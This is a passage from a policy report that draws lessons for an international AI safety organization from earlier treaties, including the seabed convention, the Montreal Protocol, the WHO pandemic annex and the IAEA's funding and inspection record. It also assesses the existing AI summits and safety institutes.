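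At the same time, governments were negotiating a code of conduct for technology transfer under the UN's trade and development body. Developing countries wanted to outlaw certain terms in licensing contracts, such as a ban on exporting goods made with the licensed technology, or a duty to hand any improvements back to the seller for free. Western governments were willing to forbid such terms only where they unreasonably restrained trade. The two sides also disagreed about whether the code should be legally binding and whose courts would settle disputes. The conference on the code opened in 1978, met six times and broke up in 1985 without adopting a text.

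Nine years later the same developing countries accepted binding rules that favored the owners of technology instead. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires its members to protect foreign companies' patents, and a member that doesn't can face trade penalties. Developing countries signed largely because the agreement came in a package with access to rich countries' markets. The package includes one duty in developing countries' favor. Rich countries must give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest states, but no one has defined how large the incentives must be.

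The climate treaty's Technology Mechanism, agreed in 2010, left out patents. It consists of a policy committee and a center in Copenhagen that answers requests for technical help, such as planning a flood warning system. The help can cost up to $250,000 per request. The planners expected the center to need about $100 million for its first five years, and it raised roughly half of that. The center has helped many countries choose and plan projects, but it has no budget for building them.

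The UN opened a Technology Bank in Turkey in 2018 for the least developed countries, its category for the poorest states. The bank reviews countries' research systems, gives scientists access to journals, and helped some countries make protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. Despite its name, it does not lend money. Turkey promised it $2 million a year for five years. The Technology Facilitation Mechanism, created in 2015, went furthest in avoiding arguments about money, because it has no fund for projects. It holds an annual forum, runs a website that lists technologies, and has helped a handful of countries write plans.

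| Mechanism | Money sought or promised | Money received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna interim fund, 1979 | $250 million over two years | Less than a quarter of the target pledged | Small projects, then a minor trust fund |
| Code of conduct, 1978–85 | None; it would have set contract rules | None | Never adopted |
| Climate technology center, from 2010 | About $100 million over five years | Roughly half | Advice and planning on request |
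| Technology Bank, 2018 | $10 million from Turkey over five years | A few million dollars a year from all donors | Research reviews, access to journals |
| Technology Facilitation Mechanism, 2015 | No project fund | None for projects | Annual forum, website, pilot plans |

Donors were stingy, as critics usually complain, but the design gave them little reason to give more. A voluntary target binds no particular donor, so each can wait for the others. Except in the climate talks, the recipients were also not accepting any limit that the donors wanted. A fund is easier to fill when it pays for something its donors need, as was later the case with the ozone treaty.

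### The seabed

Negotiators of the Law of the Sea Convention tried compulsion. In the 1970s, mining companies expected to make fortunes from lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's territory. The 1982 convention declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and to run its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

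A company that wanted a license had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one of them for the Enterprise or for a developing country. If the Enterprise could not buy the mining machinery it needed on the open market, the license holder had to sell it the same technology "on fair and reasonable commercial terms". Developing countries that took a reserved site had the same right. The obligation would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A company using someone else's technology first had to get the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too.

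In January 1982 President Ronald Reagan said that a treaty requiring the transfer of private technology could not win the Senate's approval. Other US objections included limits on production, the lack of a guaranteed US seat on the Authority's council, and a duty on governments to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The United States voted against the convention. Britain and West Germany did not sign, while France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. In 1984 eight Western industrial countries agreed to respect one another's mining sites outside the convention.

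The convention received the sixtieth ratification it needed to take effect in November 1993, but almost all 60 were from developing countries. The Authority was about to start work with hardly any members that could mine the seabed or fund it. By then the UN secretary-general had been holding quiet talks for three years on how to change the mining rules. Under the resulting agreement of July 1994, the article on compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise must buy technology on the market or get it through joint ventures, and governments no longer have to finance its first mine. The agreement also dropped the production limits and reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy.

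Germany joined within months, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under US law alone.

The industrial countries had objected to the transfer clause publicly and consistently, so removing it was necessary to get them to join. It's less clear how much this change contributed by itself, because the 1994 agreement also removed nearly everything else they disliked. By then, metal prices had also fallen, nobody was about to mine, and developing countries were giving up a share in profits that might never exist. A similar clause on AI would be harder to trade away, because the profits are already large.

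### The pandemic annex

Governments are still negotiating another bargain of this kind. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO agreement under which countries share flu viruses, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts promising WHO benefits such as a tenth of their vaccine output in a pandemic. There has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver on time.

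The Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, would extend this idea to all pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their production of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators could not agree on the details, so they left them to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing it. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete, as BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) explains.

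The dispute is mostly about when a company's obligations become binding. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), more than 80 states, mainly African and other developing countries, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 that would impose enforceable duties on users as soon as they get access. The European Union and other industrialized countries replied that blanket duties would burden a university lab doing early research as much as a vaccine maker, slow research, and encourage users to get samples elsewhere.

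In July 2026 each side put forward a full model. African states proposed a "federated" system in which countries keep control of samples and raw data and release them through a WHO network of national and regional institutions. The EU's "hybrid" would link existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Buder finds binding contracts in both models, but Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts and that its chief negotiator dislikes a "transactional approach". Most likely, the EU accepts some contracts but does not want one standard form that covers everybody from the start.

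Indonesia, speaking for the developing countries' group, answered that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Its caution is understandable, because in the Covid-19 pandemic rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines and poorer ones depended on donations that came late. A virus sample is worth much less once a vaccine exists, so a country that shares first and negotiates later loses its bargaining position.

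But the sample may be worth less than these governments think, even at the start. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, argues that a circulating virus crosses borders, so a company refused by one country can get it from another. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, also doubts that anyone could reliably trace which sequence went into which product. He proposes that governments impose the duty when a company asks to have its product authorized or sold, because the company then has no alternative.

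Love is probably right that governments' leverage lies in permission to sell, but using it would shift power to the governments of large markets. A company can do without permission to sell in a small poor country, but not in the European Union or the United States. The governments best able to enforce benefit-sharing would therefore have the least to gain from it, and one of them, the United States, left WHO in January 2026.

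### How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol set out to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. Every state has now joined, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals covered by the original controls and their early extensions. The protocol combined several inducements, most of which would not have worked without the others.

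To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The United States and the European Community together consumed well over a third, so the treaty could not take effect unless at least one of them joined. Both did, and it took effect on January 1, 1989.

Trade rules then made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. From the early 1990s, members also had to stop importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member was exempt if it could prove that it was keeping to the treaty's limits, which made it hard to call the rules ordinary protectionism.

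The pressure to join grew as membership grew. Suppose a country exports $100 million of refrigerators a year and would save $20 million a year by continuing to use CFCs. If treaty members buy 10 percent of its exports, staying out costs it $10 million in sales, which is less than it saves, so it stays out. Once members buy more than 20 percent, staying out costs more than it saves. The true threshold would be higher, because lost profits are smaller than lost sales. Each new member makes the next one more likely to join, while under the test ban each missing state gives the others a reason to wait. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992.

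China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members offered money as well as threats. Both had huge home markets, used few CFCs per person in 1987, and expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and vague promises of help. At a 1990 meeting in London, the members added a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

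The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning only the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs. It would have replaced $200,000 worth of machines anyway, and the new process will save it $100,000. The fund would pay the remaining $700,000. If a company from a rich country owned 30 percent of the factory, the grant would fall to $490,000. The costs can include patents and license fees, so the fund often buys the technology that earlier UN bodies had tried to obtain by appealing for it.

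Rich countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions and renegotiate the total every three years. They have paid well over 90 percent of what they agreed, more than $4 billion so far. They share control of the fund equally with developing countries, which hold half the seats on its executive committee. Donors had a clearer idea of what they were buying than donors to the Vienna fund did, because each converted factory reduced the damage to the ozone layer that protects them too.

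Money did not always secure access to technology. Indian companies complained that the foreign owners of one CFC substitute asked for a very high price or control of the business, and Indian chemists eventually developed their own process.

Finally, the treaty included a way to change its rules. It requires expert assessments at least every four years, with separate panels for atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology. Many members of the technology panel come from companies that use the chemicals, so they know when a replacement works. In 1987 governments had agreed only to halve CFC use by 1998. By 1990 the experts thought a complete phase-out was feasible, so governments set a deadline of 2000, and in 1992 they moved it up to 1996 for rich countries.

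Governments can make such changes to chemicals already on the list by "adjustment". An adjustment needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, and it binds every member about six months later without ratification. In 2007 members used one to bring forward the phase-out of a second group of chemicals by ten years. They have never had to hold a vote, although the possibility of one must have discouraged holding out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members added hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used as CFC substitutes, in 2016, and the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

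The system did not stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists had detected the problem from air samples without anyone entering a factory, an advantage AI inspectors would not have.

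### How much the substitutes explain

Skeptics reply that the ozone problem was easy because companies had something else to sell. This objection has considerable merit. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them. It could expect to sell the replacements at a higher price to customers who had no choice. The American government also calculated that the cuts would benefit its own people, mainly through fewer skin cancers, even if no other country acted, so it needed no outside incentive to join.

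The timing complicates this account, because in 1987 cheap substitutes existed for spray cans but nobody was selling good ones for refrigerators on a commercial scale. DuPont had said the year before that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. Electronics companies, which had thought CFCs indispensable for cleaning circuit boards, found that they could clean with water or change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The treaty created much of the demand for the substitutes that later allowed countries to tighten it.

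Methyl bromide, a pesticide added to the protocol in 1992, gives a rough test of how much substitutes mattered, since it came under the same trade rules, panels and fund but its substitutes worked less well for some crops. Rich countries were supposed to give it up by 2005, but the United States won exemptions for its strawberry growers, among others, for about another decade. Use still fell a long way, but more slowly and with more argument. So good substitutes seem to explain much of the protocol's speed. They also explain why the chemical companies stopped fighting it. The timing of China's and India's decisions to join had more to do with the fund.

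A dangerous AI model has no obvious substitute. A company barred from a very large training run could sell safer or more specialized models, but its customers may want the same general ability that makes the larger model risky. Evidence that a safer model could earn nearly as much would do more to build support for a treaty than most inducements governments can offer.

### What governments are offering on AI

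The UN has promised more than it has raised. Its report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, 2025) cites figures showing that 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. It divides countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and few experts to those that develop frontier models. For the lowest tier, it recommends a small amount of local computing supplemented by cloud services, funded by taxes, aid or philanthropy.

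Guterres then proposed a global fund. In February 2026 he put its target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). The instruments he has suggested include computing credits, shared regional centers and fellowships, according to the United Nations. A separate network for training and exchange has attracted more practical interest. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centers for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

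The regional computing pools urged at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados would give countries a basic level of computing power. Governments, companies and philanthropies would provide the pools together. The summit's closing statement urged all three, along with financial institutions, to invest more, Xinhua reported. In Africa, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February and were still working in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

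These plans resemble the Vienna fund more than the ozone fund. They rely on voluntary money and treat AI capacity as a development goal rather than as payment for accepting limits. That may be the right development policy, but a country that can get the computing power without joining a safety treaty has no extra reason to join one. The ozone fund, by contrast, pays only for members' conversions.

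### Offers that spread the danger

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974. An AI organization could make the same mistake if it supplies states with computing power for peaceful use and they divert it to other purposes.

At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, leaving nothing for buildings or electricity. The chips could reach the proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP in about five months if they were installed in one place. If they were split evenly among 100 countries, each country would get 1,000 chips and could do a hundredth as much computation in the same time. Such a pool would be useful for adapting existing models to local needs, but it would do little for a country that wanted to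 build a frontier model, at least until better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

Regional pools are somewhere in between, though the largest could produce frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could probably train such models within a few years by combining their existing and planned computing power, although they would need much more investment to keep up. The paper presents this as an opportunity, and it may be one for those countries, but a safety organization would have more frontier developers to inspect, possibly ones its own incentives had helped pay for. The UN's five tiers raise the same problem, because countries reach the top tier by learning to train large models.

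| Offer | How far it spreads dangerous capability | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | A little, since users can train their own models on its answers | Yes |
| A copy of the model itself | Completely | No |
| Computing credits in a monitored data center | Depends on the amount | Yes |
| Chips that the country owns | Depends on the number, and rises as training methods improve | Not easily |
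| Safety tests and tools | Very little, except for tests that contain weapons knowledge | No |
| Training for regulators and evaluators | Very little | No |
| Payment for the cost of inspections | Not at all | Yes |

Computing credits are easier to control than chips because the host can see how much computing each user takes, refuse very large jobs, and cut off a country that breaks the rules. CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance* suggests that a future international organization might manage access to computing and withhold it from those with unsafe practices. Recipients would dislike depending on the host, as they disliked depending on American control of the internet's root zone. They might accept a jointly governed body more readily than one government or company, if the rules for cutting a country off were clear beforehand.

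The safer offers are more useful than they seem. In a brief summarized in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI finds that building frontier models is only one way to benefit from AI, and that applications made for specific tasks have already helped in health and agriculture. The panel also finds that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Test sets written with native speakers would help the countries concerned and help developers find those weaknesses.

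The ozone fund's payment rule would also work well for AI. If a treaty required a data center in Malaysia or Kenya to install cameras and keep records for inspectors, a fund could pay the extra cost without adding any chips. This would appeal mostly to countries that already host data centers or soon will. Their membership also matters most after that of the United States and China, much as China and India mattered in 1990 because of the refrigerators they were about to buy. Countries that could jointly build frontier models would want much more, probably including guaranteed use of the best existing models.

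### Whether trade rules would work

President Macron has proposed making market access depend on AI security principles. This is the same kind of leverage that Love recommends for vaccines, and it is closer to the ozone treaty's trade rules than anything the UN has proposed. A government can bar companies from selling AI services that no recognized body has evaluated. Enforcement would be imperfect, since people can use foreign services online and download open models, but large companies and public agencies would mostly comply.

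Whether trade restrictions would work for AI depends on which countries join. In 1989 the treaty's members included the biggest producers and the biggest markets, so an outsider that lost their trade could not find a comparable replacement. If the United States stays out of an AI treaty, members that exclude uncertified models could lose access to many of the best ones. The pressure would then fall on members, whose governments would be tempted to leave as soon as their businesses fell behind. A group that included the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil might be a large enough market that American companies would accept an evaluation to keep selling there, though Washington could retaliate with tariffs.

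Vaccine manufacturers sign the WHO's influenza contracts directly, so a company can be bound even if its government has no treaty obligation to share vaccines. An AI safety organization could offer similar contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both asked the Security Council for international arrangements on testing. The companies would submit models for evaluation and provide computing credits. In return, they would receive one certificate that all the organization's members accept, saving them the cost of separate tests in dozens of countries. The American government could still forbid them to share the necessary information, and a company that found the terms inconvenient could decline to renew.

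## Staffing, funding and updating the organization

Governments that stay in an organization can still weaken it by paying their dues late. In June 2026 the IAEA had enough money to keep working only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid.

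### Four bodies compared

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people in Geneva. They organize meetings and collect members' annual reports (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The equivalent organizations for nuclear and chemical weapons are more than a hundred times larger.

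| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons support unit | 4 | About $1.4 million around 2020, including meetings |
| Chemical weapons organization (OPCW) | About 500 | €82.9 million in 2026, with €33.2 million for verification |
| IAEA | About 2,500 | €435.8 million for operations in 2025, plus donations |
| UN's AI panel and dialogue | Drawn from existing UN offices | No dues of their own |

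The biological unit is small because governments gave it little to do, and a bigger budget would not give it the right to inspect anything.

No treaty established the UN's scientific panel on AI or the accompanying yearly dialogue among governments, so no state owes them dues. In 2025 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources, which are shrinking. The UN's 2026 budget cuts 2,900 posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and members were $1.586 billion behind on their dues in December 2025.

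### What late dues do to inspections

An *assessed contribution* is a payment that each member owes under the organization's rules, usually based on national income. A *voluntary contribution* is a donation, and the donor generally chooses what it funds. The IAEA calculates dues for safeguards (its inspections and related checks) separately from dues for its other work, and poorer members pay a reduced share of the safeguards costs. An AI organization could do the same, since most of its inspections would take place in a few rich countries.

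The United States and China owe 45 percent of the IAEA's dues, about $250 million a year, and both increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The column, co-written by a former IAEA chief of staff, compares the delays to bullying. Part of the cause may be routine, because the American budget year starts in October and Washington has paid many international bodies late for decades. The IAEA takes away a member's vote only when the member is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can withhold a great deal of money without penalty.

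In 2023 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency was running out of money and would "grind to a halt" within a month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

Late payments in 2025 forced OPCW staff to take €3 million from the organization's reserve, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Members want the reserve to hold €8 million to €9 million, according to the OPCW's budget decision (2025). That amount would cover little more than five weeks of spending.

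Some governments also insist on "zero nominal growth", which keeps a budget at the same number of euros each year regardless of inflation. At 3 percent inflation, ten years of this would cut the budget's purchasing power by about a quarter. The United States supports the policy for the OPCW in its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council*.

The OPCW has planned 210 industrial inspections for 2026 instead of the usual 241. India objected in *Agenda 10(e)* that the same budget could pay for all 241. Nearly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so inspectors would reach the average site about once every 21 years with 241 visits a year, and about once every 24 years with 210. The director-general warned in March that even 210 might not be possible because of travel costs, security problems and restrictions in several countries.

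Donations fill some of the gaps in regular budgets, and the OPCW's mission in Syria depends mainly on them. Besides the €435.8 million in its 2025 operating budget, the IAEA listed €160.8 million of work that it had no regular money for. But donors pay for what interests them, and a country under inspection can complain that its rivals are paying the inspectors.

Unpaid dues have already delayed talks on AI. The autonomous weapons group had to postpone its first formal session from August to November 2017 because some governments had not paid their share of the costs.

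An AI organization could suspend the voting rights of members that are six months behind on their dues, and keep a reserve that covers half a year of spending. It could also charge companies for evaluations, as the European Medicines Agency charges drug makers. Fees would make it less dependent on the US and Chinese governments, but they could also give the companies it evaluates influence over it. Companies should therefore owe the fee whatever the result, and have no say in who does the evaluation.

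### How the IAEA's powers grew

When the IAEA began in 1957, its inspectors checked only the reactors and shipments that governments had agreed to put under safeguards. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, its members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but in practice inspectors still checked only what a government had declared. They measured material at agreed points inside declared plants and compared the results with the plants' records. The rules allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely used them.

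Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with equipment it had not declared, some of it in other buildings at the same center. Inspectors learned the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when they had the same sweeping access that later exposed Iraq's germ weapons.

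The IAEA's board first made better use of the powers it already had. In 1992 it confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and it later approved new techniques such as wiping surfaces to look for traces of uranium. Measures that went further needed each state's consent, so the board put them into the Additional Protocol, a model agreement it approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on its nuclear research, uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force.

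Governments did not have to renegotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it already obliged members to accept safeguards, and the IAEA had staff who could work out what had gone wrong and a board that could act on it. Belfield expects AI institutions to develop in a similar way, with early rules creating pressure to close loopholes. The Soviet biological weapons program was an equally serious scandal for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention had no inspectorate to strengthen, and governments failed to create one.

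This is a good argument for founding an AI organization with modest powers instead of waiting for governments to accept strong ones. But it relies on a failure coming to light in time. Inspectors discovered Iraq's program because of a war over Kuwait, before Iraq had a bomb, and the Additional Protocol took another six years. An undetected failure in AI could do much more damage in six years.

### The limits in Iran

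Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. The IAEA's findings led to Security Council sanctions, and then to a 2015 deal that included very intrusive inspections. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, and that the deal became much weaker after the United States left it in 2018. Iran had signed the Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

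On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

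The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025. A second war stopped all their field work in February 2026, and by June they had resumed it only at the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA (2026) said it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

In November the United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks did drive the inspectors out, but Iran has since refused to let them back into the bombed sites, although the IAEA sees no technical reason they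 can't return.

Better treaty language would not have prevented this, but giving inspectors more information before access ended might have reduced the damage. Cameras and meters in AI data centers should therefore send their readings abroad continuously, so that inspectors who suddenly lose access still have a recent record of where the chips were.

### Keeping the rules current

The Additional Protocol stays up to date through two annexes, which list the activities and equipment that states must report. The IAEA's board can change either list on the advice of experts, and the change takes effect four months later. The annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the adjustments to the ozone treaty follow the same principle. In an AI treaty, the reporting threshold for training runs would belong in an annex, but the duty to report should be in the main text, where it would be hard to remove.

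A standing scientific panel usually has the job of noticing when an annex is out of date. The OPCW has one, and its director-general set up a temporary group on AI in December 2024. By March 2026 the group had published its report, but the full panel had not yet formally adopted it. The biological convention has no such panel. In August 2025 its members were discussing one based on the OPCW's, but they disagreed about what "consensus" should mean in its reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). A year later, NTI noted progress on how often the panel would report.

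Members of the biological convention review it about every five years, which would be too infrequent for AI. Epoch AI finds that training computation grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest training runs would be about 3,000 times larger at one review than at the one before, and they would grow more than sevenfold in the fifteen months that the OPCW's group needed to produce its report. Even the yearly revision that some treaty proposals include might be too slow unless the staff could propose urgent changes between revisions.

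An expiry clause forces governments to make a decision, whereas they can ignore a review date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 after the nuclear powers made new promises about disarmament. But expiry also helps any government that wants to end an arrangement, as Russia did in 2017 when it vetoed the renewal of the Syria investigation. Expiry clauses are therefore safer for single technical rules than for the organization itself. The drafters should still specify what happens if members can't agree on a replacement. For example, the old rule could stay in force, or the scientific panel's latest recommendation could take over.

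### Hiring people who understand frontier models

A salary at an international organization is good for a chemist but low for a leading AI researcher. The OPCW job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* offered about $8,727 a month, or roughly $105,000 a year. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. According to the European Union's June statement, the IAEA has even extended its savings measures to staff benefits.

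The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation", and its *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer (P-3)* offered a two-year contract with a limit on total service. Short terms might suit an AI body, because its experts' knowledge would quickly go out of date. But an evaluator who expects to work for an AI company in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing that company.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can hire good people if a government is willing to pay. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including former senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its funding of about £66 million a year was almost as much as the OPCW's whole budget. The institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, far more than most British civil servants earn but well below what AI companies pay. Its American counterpart started with much less, about $10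 million from Congress for 2024.

An international organization would find it hard to copy the British institute because so many members would have to approve the money. It could borrow staff from national institutes, but China might not trust an inspector paid by the British or American government. A founding text could instead let the director set salaries outside the usual UN scale for a limited number of technical posts.

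Computing would be expensive too. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would cost $30 million, about a third of the OPCW's annual budget. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so the organization might need fewer chips, or could rent them. It could also run its tests on the company's machines, but would then have to check that the company was giving it the right model.

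### Signs of decline

Unpaid dues are the easiest sign to check. UNODA's *Latest Information* links to regular reports on which governments have paid their dues for the Biological Weapons Convention and three other disarmament treaties. Because many governments pay late in the year, comparing the same month in different years is more reliable. Unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget rose from $1.255 billion at the end of September 2021 to $1.87 billion four years later, according to United Nations (2025). The number of members that had paid in full also rose, from 130 to 136, so a few large debtors probably account for most of the increase in unpaid dues.

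Vacant posts are harder to interpret. About 18 percent of UN posts were empty before the 2026 cuts because there was no money to replace people who left, according to *UN will cut 2026 budget by $577m by slashing workforce*. But a single vacancy means little. For example, OPCW advertised one of its most important jobs for a second time in 2026 (*Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*), but perhaps only because the first round produced no suitable candidate.

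Another sign is a series of meetings that deal only with procedure. Russia's objections over observers have made the Biological Weapons Convention's annual meetings since 2022 "minimal procedural affairs", according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The December 2025 meeting, attended by 119 delegations, was planned for three days but closed on the first without agreed rules or a program of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), although members had submitted 44 working papers. The next annual meeting is due to start on December 14, 2026.

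An observer should also check what decisions a body's reports record. The December 2025 report recorded the dates set for four more meetings, but otherwise mostly listed participants and documents. Performance figures can also mislead. The OPCW met its target of 200 industrial inspections in 2025, but that target was well below the usual number.

A treaty can do some good even as its institutions decline. CBW Events (2026) notes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, despite the convention's weak institutions. Hardly any government admits to wanting such weapons, which helps the ban survive with a staff of four. Governments and companies openly want more capable AI, so a neglected AI organization could rely much less on their restraint.

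## Judging the AI bodies that exist

Governments have been setting up international bodies for AI since 2020. These bodies review research, host debates or compare ways of testing models. None can enter a data center or give a company an order. The first stopped being a separate organization after four years.

### The first body to stall

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modeled on the climate panel. The United States held out because it feared the panel would lead to regulation, and joined only in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented the project as a way for democracies to counter China. In 2026 he told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift toward global governance. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020.

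The Global Partnership on AI had no treaty and no compulsory dues. Experts in four working groups wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Canada and France paid for the two centers that supported the groups, and a small secretariat worked from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Membership grew to 29. In July 2024 the members agreed to fold the partnership into the OECD's AI program, which took the partnership's name.

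The evidence on why the partnership stalled is mostly circumstantial. Its work overlapped with that of its host, the OECD, which had published AI principles in 2019 and had its own committee working on them. Its expert centers also depended heavily on two governments. The strongest evidence is that members took the work elsewhere when AI became urgent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The G7 started a separate process in 2023 and gave the partnership a supporting role, Britain called a summit, and the UN appointed its own advisory group.

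The ITU's attempts to enter internet governance failed for a similar reason: other organizations were already doing the job. Those attempts caused a fight between blocs of states, but most of the partnership's members already belonged to the OECD, and they merged the two without much argument.

### Summits that changed their subject

At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and many of them later did.

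Safety then became a smaller part of the program. France called its February 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave much of it to investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India called its February 2026 meeting an "AI Impact Summit" and emphasized development. The series has no charter, budget or permanent staff, so each host can choose a subject that suits it.

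The focus of the UN's summits on the information society drifted the other way, from unequal access to control of the internet. But in Tunis, governments were arguing over a power that the United States already held, and they had to reach some kind of deal. No AI summit has had to settle a comparable dispute.

The Bletchley summit did lead to a series of scientific reports. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, who controlled the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to the report. The series therefore relies on one government's willingness to continue.

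### The institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Others followed, and in November 2024 ten members (nine countries and the European Union) held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. China was not a member, and the network has no treaty. Its members run joint tests, the first on an open model from Meta, and have found that small differences in method can change the results. That finding is useful to anyone hoping to write an international testing rule.

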